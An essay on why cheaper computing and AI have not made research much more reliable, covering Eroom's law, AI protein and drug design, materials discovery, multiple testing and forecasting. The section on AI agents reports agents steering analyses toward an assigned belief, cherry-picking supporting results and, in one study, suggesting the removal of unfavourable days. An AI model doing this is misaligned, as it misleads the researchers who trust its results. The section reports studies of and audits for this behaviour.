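Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold increase. Scannell and three co-authors named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

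Over the same period, nearly every tool the researchers used became cheaper or faster. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes less than a thousandth of the labour it did in the 1960s. If throughput limited drug discovery, drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

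The 2012 paper offered four explanations. New drugs have to beat the old ones, which remain on sale as cheap generics. Regulators have demanded more evidence of safety since thalidomide caused birth defects around 1960. Companies used to high profits tended to respond to every problem by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve the odds that a drug works in people.

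A popular alternative explanation is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that this is nearly circular, since people usually judge how hard a discovery is by how much it cost to make. They also think its supporters underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. But their own explanation is a more precise version of the same idea, in which researchers have used up the good tests. Researchers once tested stomach acid drugs on dogs, and the results predicted the effect in people well. The drugs they found this way worked, so companies no longer needed the test. Researchers keep using poor tests because those tests haven't led to a cure and they have nothing better. On this account, the average ρ of the tests in use fell as researchers stopped using the good ones.

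Companies may also have chosen worse tests because those tests were faster. Scannell and colleagues give the example of antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million against isolated bacterial proteins and found fewer useful drugs. A test-tube screen would have rejected Prontosil, one of the early successes. It cured infected mice but does nothing to bacteria in a test tube, because the body has to break it down into the active compound first. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the later researchers, because the earlier ones had first pick of the compounds.

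Hepatitis C is a cleaner example because the disease stayed the same while the test improved. Researchers struggled to grow the virus in the laboratory, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. Then they developed *replicons*, pieces of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cultured cells. Companies used replicons to screen and improve drugs, and the resulting treatments now cure most patients.

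These examples show that predictive validity can matter a great deal, but they don't show that it caused Eroom's law. Scannell and Bosley's model implies that a modest fall in ρ would have been enough to cancel the gains in throughput. Nobody has measured whether the average ρ fell, and Scannell and Bosley present the fall as a hypothesis. Scannell says in the Oxford article that he can't tell how much of any fall came from using up the best tests and how much from choosing poor ones.

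The decline stopped around 2010, and Scannell says in the interview that the number of new drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat since then. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis by Ringel and others that partly attributes this to better genetic evidence, which helps companies match drugs to the right patients and pick rare diseases with simple genetic causes. That would fit their theory, since it amounts to an increase in ρ. But the improvement only stopped the decline, and so far neither better tests nor faster computers have made drugs noticeably cheaper to find.

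### Proteins designed by AI

In protein design, computing has improved the test itself. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, and researchers can design small new proteins, called *binders*, to do this. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) notes that early projects had to make and test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, whereas recent ones need only tens or hundreds. One reason is that AI programs descended from or similar to AlphaFold are now better at predicting how a design will fit its target, so researchers make only the most promising designs.

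Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, had the company's Claude models run the whole process of designing binders for 16 targets. The models chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran specialised design programs and ranked 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One target gave no usable measurements. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Of the designs the models ranked first, 49% bound.

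The experiment also gives some evidence on the value of extra computing. One model, Mythos Preview, designed binders for the same 13 targets twice. 27% of its designs bound when it worked on all its targets at once, compared with 37% when it worked on one at a time with 2.8 times as much computing for each. Shanehsazzadeh points out that the gain may have come from concentrating on a single target instead of from the extra computing.

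The computer's scores were much better at some predictions than others. They were fairly good at separating binders from failures on the same target. They were poor at predicting how tightly a binder would hold, with a correlation of only 0.16 among the designs that bound. They also gave little warning of a complete failure. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, although their scores were only slightly lower than those for VEGF-A, a protein that promotes blood vessel growth, where 54 of 90 bound. (The designs had already passed a filter based on similar scores, which makes the scores look less informative than they are.)

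In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, had designed the shapes of binders by reasoning and writing code, without a specialised biology model. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. All five targets had at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target.

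The 10.9% is the PPV of the whole procedure, not just of GPT-6.2's judgement. A specialised program chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others checked the designs to select which to make. General-purpose models still seem weak at that kind of checking. When OpenAI had its best internal model predict proteins' structures from their amino acids, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2, one of the two programs that selected the designs, averaged 0.93.

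凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, compares the 10.9% with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* gives 16% for Chai-2, which designs antibodies, and describes this as more than a hundred times better than earlier computational methods. The teams chose different targets and set different tasks, so these percentages can't be used to rank the programs. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, the share of designs that bound ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the target, so a team could double its average by picking easier targets.

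Binding is also only an early test. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how tightly its proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. A protein can bind tightly to its target and still not help a patient, either because it doesn't change what the target does or because the target has little to do with the disease.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Clinical trials come much closer to measuring the real outcome. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the drugs from AI-focused companies that had completed each phase by the end of 2023. In phase I, which tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II, which tests effectiveness, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about 30%.

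With only ten drugs, the phase II result is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 74%, so it can't show whether AI has helped. The phase I result is stronger. BIO put the usual phase I rate at 52%. If AI raised it to 88% and the later rates stayed the same, the share of drugs that get from phase I to approval would rise from 7.9% to about 13%. But the later rates might change, and some of these companies may have done well in phase I by choosing targets that other drugs had already shown to be safe.

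This is roughly the pattern the model would predict. Chemists have plenty of data on which molecules dissolve, reach the bloodstream or damage the liver, so a program can learn to predict these properties fairly well. They have much less data on whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease. *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* (林, 2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports a similar point from the chemist Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules. He said at a Shanghai conference that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but no good model of a patient.

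American regulators had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, for psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027. Even if regulators approve it, people will disagree about what that proves, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Another company already had an approved psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein, so approval would be good evidence that computers can help design a molecule but weak evidence that they can identify which protein to target.

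Rentosertib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target as well as design the molecule. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty patients, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Yicai reported in September 2026 that the first patient had joined the phase III trial.

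Companies can use AI to produce drug candidates much faster than they can test them on patients. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) cites the investor Bruce Booth, who expects an abundance of AI-designed drugs to make the industry less productive overall. That would happen if the extra candidates were no better than the old ones, since companies would pay for more failed trials. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start with a good biological test and then use AI to run it on a larger scale. He objects to using AI with poor biological data, which "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

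### New materials from GNoME and A-Lab

Materials scientists have had a similar argument about two projects, both published in *Nature* in November 2023. In the first, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to search for new crystals. It proposed candidates and predicted which would be stable, meaning they would not break down into other compounds. The researchers checked the predictions with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics and trained the system on the results. By the end, more than 80% of the structures GNoME picked were stable according to this calculation, up from less than 6% at the start. The search produced 2.2 million structures, of which the team listed about 380,000 as the most stable.

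The 80% measures agreement with another calculation, which treats the crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. That calculation doesn't determine whether anyone can make the material or would want to. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which provides some experimental evidence. But nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the 736 successes don't give a success rate.

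In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 380,000 crystals and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements that make them impractical. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the materials. Both sides could be right, because the paper claimed the crystals were stable and the critics questioned whether they were useful.

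The second project, A-Lab, did make materials. It is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and heats powders, identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays, and adjusts the recipe if it fails. Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. They chose the targets with the help of stability calculations, including some from Google DeepMind.

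Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are *disordered*. In an ordered crystal, two metals might occupy alternating positions in a fixed pattern, while in a disordered one they are scattered among those positions at random. Neither the calculations, which had predicted ordered crystals, nor the software used to analyze the X-ray data accounted for disorder, so the software could misidentify a known disordered compound as a new ordered one. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the two tests had the same flaw, so passing the second added little evidence beyond passing the first.

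Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better. He defended the work as a demonstration of what a laboratory can do without human help. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which made and measured dozens of samples in 17 days, but it doesn't answer the objection that the compounds were not new.

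## Correcting for the number of hypotheses tried

Even a test with high predictive validity sometimes passes a false hypothesis by chance. The more hypotheses researchers try, the more false ones pass, and computers have made trying them very easy. This problem is called *multiple testing*. Statisticians have several ways to correct for it, and some of the best need a lot of computing. So a faster computer can make a field's findings less reliable if researchers use it only to try more hypotheses, or more reliable if they use it to make these corrections.

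### How cheap tests can lower the PPV

Suppose a laboratory has time for 100 tests a year, and its researchers test the ideas they find most plausible. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the power is 80% and the threshold is 5%, as in the earlier genetics example, then an average of 8 true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones pass, so the PPV is again 64%.

Then the laboratory gets a faster computer and runs 10,000 tests. The researchers didn't have 10,000 good ideas, so most of the new hypotheses are implausible, and only one in a hundred is true. 80 true hypotheses pass, along with 495 false ones. The laboratory has made ten times as many true discoveries, but only 14% of its positive results are true, and it can't tell which ones they are.

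The general formula is short. Let π be the prior probability, which is the share of the tested hypotheses that are true. Let 1 − β be the power and α the threshold. True positives then make up (1 − β)π of all tests and false positives make up α(1 − π), so

PPV = (1 − β)π / ((1 − β)π + α(1 − π))

The positive predictive value (PPV) is easier to calculate with odds. Pauker (2005) points out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α, which here is 0.8/0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. The faster computer did not change this factor of 16, but it lowered the PPV because the researchers used it to test hypotheses that were less likely to be true.

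The political scientist Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects AI to make the existence of a study less informative. When a study was expensive, readers could take its existence as a sign that somebody thought the idea worth checking. They can infer much less from a study that cost almost nothing.

The laboratory can fix the problem with a stricter threshold. At 0.0005 instead of 0.05, a positive result multiplies the odds by 1,600, as long as the power stays at 80%:

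| What the laboratory does | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, threshold 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 10,000 tests, threshold 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10,000 tests, threshold 0.0005, same sample size | about 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 10,000 tests, threshold 0.0005, samples 2.4 times as large | 80 | 5 | 94% |

To keep all 80 true discoveries, the laboratory needs more data for each test, which a computer usually can't supply. But even with the old sample size, it makes three times as many true discoveries as it did with 100 tests, and its findings are more reliable. Mass testing did harm only because the researchers kept a threshold suited to a small number of tests.

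Wren (2005) objected in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* that nobody knows the prior probability. This is a serious problem for a single hypothesis, but researchers who test thousands can estimate how many of their discoveries are false without knowing it. If all 10,000 hypotheses were false, about 5 would pass at a threshold of 0.0005. Since 85 passed, the laboratory can estimate that no more than about 6% of its discoveries are false. At the 5% threshold, it would have expected up to 500 false positives among 575 discoveries and known that the results were unreliable. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg turned this reasoning into a standard procedure for controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of discoveries that are false.

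### Whether most published findings are false

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the PPV formula famous by applying it to medical research. In one example, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the 5% significance threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

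He also added a term for bias, *u*, the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive, for example because they dropped some patients or tried extra subgroups. Bias can undo the benefit of a strict threshold. If *u* is 10%, the laboratory that ran 10,000 tests at 0.0005 would report about 1,080 positive results instead of 85, and fewer than 8% would be true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that this makes the argument partly circular, because assuming a bias of even 10% means that hardly any study can provide strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that even without bias, the PPV is probably below 50% for most research other than large studies and randomised trials. Goodman and Greenland are right that a fixed *u* is too pessimistic at strict thresholds, since it is much harder to manipulate a null result to reach p < 0.0005 than p < 0.05.

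Goodman and Greenland also disputed his claim that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same questions. They argued that more studies produce more false positives but not a larger share of them. Whether they are right depends on which results the teams publish. Suppose ten teams each test the laboratory's original 100 hypotheses. Together they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positives are true, as before. But if the teams publish only their successes and readers believe any link that at least one team found, readers will believe all 10 true links and about 36 false ones, so only 22% of their beliefs are true. If readers could see all the results and accepted only links that three or more teams found, they would believe 10 true links and about one false one.

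Genetics at the time looked more like the bad case. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Other researchers have tried to measure the share of false findings. A result's *p-value* is the chance of getting one at least as strong if there is no real effect, so a result passes the 5% threshold if its p-value is below 0.05. In *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, Jager and Leek (2013) collected the p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals. Using methods from genomics, similar to those behind the estimate above, they concluded that about 14% of the reported positive results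 were false. Journals may have left out negative results, which would distort this figure. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) allowed for this omission and put the false discovery risk for clinical trials at 13%.

These figures contradict the title of Ioannidis's paper more than its contents. He had estimated that a finding from a good, large randomised trial is true about 85% of the time, which nearly matches them. His low estimates were for exploratory research, where few of the hypotheses tested are true. A sample of leading medical journals can't establish how reliable that research is.

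### Patterns in random numbers

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how easily a search for predictors can produce convincing results from random data. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and ran a *regression*, which fits a formula that predicts one column from the others. Then, as many researchers do, he kept only the predictors that looked promising, those with a p-value below 0.25, and ran the regression again on the same data.

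Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, did it a thousand times, which is now easy. The first regression explained about half of the variation in the target column, because 50 predictors can always fit much of the variation in 100 rows. But the p-value of the overall test averaged 0.50, as it should for random data. After the screening, the average fell to 0.011. Anyone who saw only the second regression would think it was strong evidence, although all the data were random.

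The simplest protection is *held-out data*. The researcher chooses the predictors using half of the rows and tests them on the other half. This works as long as the researcher tests on the held-out half only once. If they keep adjusting the formula and retesting it, the held-out half becomes part of the search.

Another remedy, which takes much more computing, is to average over all possible models instead of picking the best one. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) fitted all 1,048,576 possible combinations of 20 random predictors and averaged the results, giving more weight to combinations that fitted well with few predictors. The resulting 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so about 96% of the time, compared with 42% for a standard method that picks one combination.

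They also tried a predictor with a weak but real effect of 0.05. When the standard method selected it, the estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the method selected the predictor only when chance exaggerated its effect. Averaging gave 0.031, which is too small but much closer. They couldn't repeat this with Freedman's 50 predictors because there are about a quadrillion possible combinations.

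Investors face the same problem when they choose a trading strategy by backtest. They often judge strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. They usually consider a ratio of 1 good. If a strategy is worthless, its measured ratio over *y* years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. The best of many worthless strategies will therefore look good, especially in a short backtest.

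Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that an investor with five years of data who tries about 45 independent worthless strategies can expect the best one to have a ratio of 1. They also generated a random series of prices, which had no real pattern, and searched it for the best days of the month to buy and sell. They found a rule with a ratio of 1.27.

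By the same calculation, an investor who tries a thousand strategies needs more than ten years of data to keep the luckiest strategy's expected Sharpe ratio below 1, and one who tries a million needs about 24 years. A computer can test a million strategies in an afternoon, but it can't supply the extra years of real prices that testing so many requires.

### A survey of 250,000 people that was less accurate than a poll of 1,000

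Strict thresholds and held-out data protect against luck, but not against data that are wrong in the same direction every time. In early 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used Facebook to ask about 250,000 Americans a week whether they had had a Covid vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the answers with official counts and found that by May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, although its stated margin of error was tiny. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 carefully recruited people was much closer.

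One of Bradley's co-authors, Xiao-Li Meng, had derived a formula that explains how this can happen:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who answer, σ is the spread of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they took part. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32, and σ is about 0.5. If vaccinated people were slightly more likely to respond, so that ρ was 0.01, the error would be 16 points. A random sample of ten people would have a typical error of about the same size.

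If the researchers had surveyed a million people a week with the same bias, the error would have roughly halved. But their margin of error would have halved too, leaving them just as overconfident. More data of this kind would also pass any significance threshold.

### Brain scans and genes

In brain imaging, researchers used large-scale computing to discover that their standard methods were unreliable. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into roughly 100,000 small cubes, and researchers test each one for activity. The three most popular software packages corrected for the number of tests with formulas that estimate how large a cluster of active cubes could appear by chance. The formulas relied on assumptions about how activity in neighbouring cubes is related.

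Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested those assumptions by brute force. They took scans of 499 healthy people who were lying at rest, drew small groups at random and analysed them as if they had taken part in an experiment. There was no real effect, so any result was a false positive. After about three million analyses, they found that the packages, which should have reported something 5% of the time, did so up to 70% of the time under some settings. (Eklund and colleagues first suggested that the problem might affect 40,000 studies. They withdrew that figure, and Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 had used the worst settings.)

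A slower method, the *permutation test*, did much better. The researcher shuffles the labels, for instance by moving people at random between the patient group and the healthy group, then repeats the whole analysis and records the strongest result anywhere in the brain. Thousands of shuffles show how strong the best result tends to be when the labels mean nothing. The researcher accepts a result from the real labels only if it is stronger than 95% of the best results from the shuffles. This corrects for the size of the search because every shuffle repeats the search. The test was too slow for routine use when the packages were new, but Eklund and colleagues found that it kept false positives close to 5% in most cases.

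Psychiatric genetics improved even more. For years, researchers chose a *candidate gene* that seemed likely to affect depression, often because of its role in brain chemistry, and tested it in a few hundred people. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border et al., 2019) re-examined 18 of these genes, each studied at least ten times before. In samples of up to 443,264 people, they were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

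Genome-wide studies replaced that approach. Researchers test millions of variants across the genome, which amounts to about a million independent tests. They divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*, so a variant must have a p-value below 0.00000005. To keep 80% power at this threshold, a study needs only about five times as many people as at 5%, though the samples must be huge anyway because each variant has such a small effect. In 2019, Howard and colleagues used data from about 800,000 people to find 102 variants linked to depression, and 87 of those links replicated in a separate sample of 1.3 million.

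Candidate-gene researchers tested few hypotheses and chose them with care, but they overestimated how good their guesses were, so the formula favours them less than it might seem to. Ioannidis had predicted that fields with mass testing "should have extremely low PPV", and at a 5% threshold he would have been right. With the strict threshold, testing the 100,000 variants in his schizophrenia example would produce an average of 0.005 false positives. Computers made millions of tests practical, but geneticists also needed cheap ways to read DNA and a willingness to pool their samples.

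### AI agents that analyse the same data many times

Researchers can also search for a significant result without testing new hypotheses, by analysing the same data in different ways. They have to decide which people to exclude, what to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, and each decision usually has several reasonable options. In one experiment, 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 of the teams found significant evidence that they do.

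One such experiment in finance used 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of labour, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Gao and Xiao ran a similar experiment with 150 AI agents, which are programs that write and run their own analysis code. It took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Each agent studied six questions about trading in a large American stock fund.

The agents disagreed too. The middle half of their estimates of how fast trading volume had changed spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Both measures are reasonable, so the question was too vague to have one answer. The disagreement hardly changed when other AI agents reviewed the reports. It shrank a lot after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao concluded that the agents were largely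 copying them. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

It matters more whether someone can push an agent towards the answer they want. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents given opposing views of immigration differed 72% as much as human researchers who held those views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

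The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round but diverged as they saw more results. When an early result went against their assigned belief, they tended to find a reason to adjust that result. A separate AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human reviewers approved 31 of 40 sampled reports. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could afford to keep trying.

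Two other experiments found that belief alone has less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of agents who reported support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among those encouraged to search for it than among those told the hypothesis was implausible.

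*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration question as Miao and colleagues, with newer models. A stated belief didn't noticeably change the agents' estimates. When the agents were asked to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Anthropic's Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while OpenAI's Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates had hardly changed, so a reader who checked them could have noticed that they didn't support the conclusion.

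The experiments' findings about beliefs may differ partly because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one result out of 100, which left plenty of room to choose a convenient one. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced. The Alizadeh study also had only 20 runs of each kind, so it could have missed a small effect.

Reviewers seem to do better when they can see the analyses tried as well as the final report. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis and approved both sides' work at about the same rate. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the complete record of each run. It rejected more than half of the runs by agents who had been told to look for support, compared with about 22% of the others. The rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it.

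AI agents can also help correct the problem, because they make it affordable to run all the reasonable analyses and report how the results vary. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis*. For about $100, Miao and colleagues produced 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, of which 71% gave a negative effect. When they compared published human results with this collection, 40% of the statistically significant ones were among the most extreme 5% of possible results, which suggests that researchers had selected them.

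Gao and Xiao used agents in the same way to re-examine ten published management studies, for tens of dollars each. The agents usually found an effect in the published direction, but it often wasn't statistically significant. In two of the studies, none of the analyses that the agents considered valid gave a significant result in the published direction. Those findings could still be true, because an AI agent judged which analyses were valid, and it may have rejected some choices that the original researchers had good reasons to make.

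### Signs that nobody corrected for the search

Readers usually see only the result of a search, so a count of what the researchers tried is the most useful thing to look for. In an example from *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Claude Code looked for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, between more education and fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned test. But nine variables already make 36 pairs, and 36 independent comparisons of pure noise have an even chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower. When researchers use AI, the count should include prompts, and *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) lists unreported failed prompts among the warning signs.

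Another sign is an exclusion or a time period that nobody would have chosen in advance. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that helped staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked whether there was "any 7-day period" with a significant result, and in some sessions the agent itself suggested removing days with unfavourable results. The company now checks completed sessions for these practices and for experiments that people extended after seeing the results.

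A plan that researchers published before collecting the data is good evidence against such choices only if they couldn't have tried the analysis first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that they can always try it first when the data come from an AI model that is already available. It proposes that they commit to a plan before a model exists, then run the plan on that model once it does.

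The distribution of p-values can also suggest a hidden search. If a set of studies has 80% power and the effects are real, about a quarter of the significant results should have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with about four-fifths if none of the effects are real. In his reply to Goodman and Greenland, Ioannidis noted that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Low power could explain some of that, so a cluster of results just under 0.05 justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there was a hidden search.

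Surprisingly large effects deserve the same suspicion, since selection tends to exaggerate them. Briggs cites evidence that significant published estimates in political science are about three times as large as those researchers get when they repeat the studies. Claims that a result is "robust" to other methods are also worth checking. In five of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao re-examined, the published text made such a claim but the paper's own data didn't support it.

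## Comparing fields where predictions are scored against outcomes

Hidden searches do less harm in fields where predictions can soon be checked against outcomes. A forecaster who predicts Thursday's temperature on Monday gets a score on Thursday, however many methods they tried. Some of these scores go back decades, so researchers can check whether predictions became more accurate as computers became more powerful.

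Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared weather forecasting, protein structure prediction, oil exploration, chess and Go in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. For weather, they used temperature forecasts from NOAA, the American weather agency. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. For proteins, they used CASP, a contest in which teams predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Judges compare each prediction with the shape found by experiment and score it from 0 to 100.

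### What ten times the computing went with

In each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the computing power:

| Field | Change with ten times the computing | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, three days ahead | error 0.33°F lower | 22 | 94% |
| Temperature, seven days ahead | error 0.30°F lower | 18 | 73% |
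| Protein structure | 6.7 points higher (out of 100) | 5 | 87% |
| Chess | 242 rating points higher | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points higher | 104 | 49% |
| BP's offshore exploration | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 33 | 85% |

A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80%. The protein result is based on five programs, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers reviewed reported how much computing the program used. The oil result is weaker still, because it covers only BP. The researchers planned to study four companies but dropped three whose data were sparse or implausible. BP's figure also depends on an adjustment for the easy wells running out.

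The line for three-day forecasts is

error = 5.0 − 0.33 × log₁₀ *C*

where *C* is the computer's speed in billions of calculations per second. When *C* is 1, the expected error is 5.0°F, and when *C* is a million, it is 3.0°F. Every tenfold increase removes the same third of a degree, so removing a whole degree takes about a thousand times the computing. Forecasts improved steadily only because NOAA's computing grew exponentially, by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five or six years.

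Chess shows where this pattern comes from. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, a program that looks one move further ahead has to examine ten times as many positions. Similarly, halving the width of the cells in a weather simulation takes about sixteen times as much computing, so a computer ten times as fast can make the cells only about 1.8 times narrower.

The line is unreliable for predicting future error, though, because a curve on which each tenfold increase in computing power removes 8% of the remaining error fits the three-day forecasts nearly as well. NOAA would need about 35,000 times as much computing power to halve the 2017 error if the line is right, and about 300 million times as much if the curve is.

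### Whether the computing caused the improvement

Two things that rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. As NOAA's computers got faster, forecasters also gained weather satellites, better programs and better ways of turning observations into a starting point for the simulation. The regression includes only computing, so its estimate of computing's effect also includes the effects of these other improvements.

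A standard check is to compare changes instead of levels. If faster computers cause better forecasts, error should fall most when computing power rises most. An appendix to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports this test. For three-day forecasts, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 0.21°F drop in error, and computing power explained 37% of the variation, compared with 94% when using levels. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, there was no significant relationship. In chess, computing power explained only 3% of the variation in the same test. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is too strict because programmers need time to take advantage of a new machine.

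Their main argument for causation is that buyers test whether more computing helps before they buy a faster machine. NOAA can give a forecast two hours to run instead of the usual one, see whether it gets more accurate, and use the result to justify the purchase. Thompson adds in MIT News' *Q&A* that forecasts improved sharply when NOAA installed a bigger computer. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show that computing produced 94% of the improvement. He also says users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to benefit from faster machines, so some of the improvement that the regression attributes to computing is due to programmers' work.

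To separate the effect of computing power from that of better programs, someone has to keep the program fixed and change only the computing power. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, estimated that their machine would gain 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed. That is close to the 242 points in the historical data, so most of the correlation in chess may well be causal. Better programs mattered too. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer.

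Protein structure prediction shows the opposite result. Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, used more computing to generate more candidate shapes for each protein. The text of the Thompson paper gives the gains from ten times the computing as 3% to 8%, but the coefficients in its table amount to only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. Across the five different programs, the gain was 6.7 points, so more computing with the same method produced about a tenth of that or less.

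### AlphaFold and learned weather models

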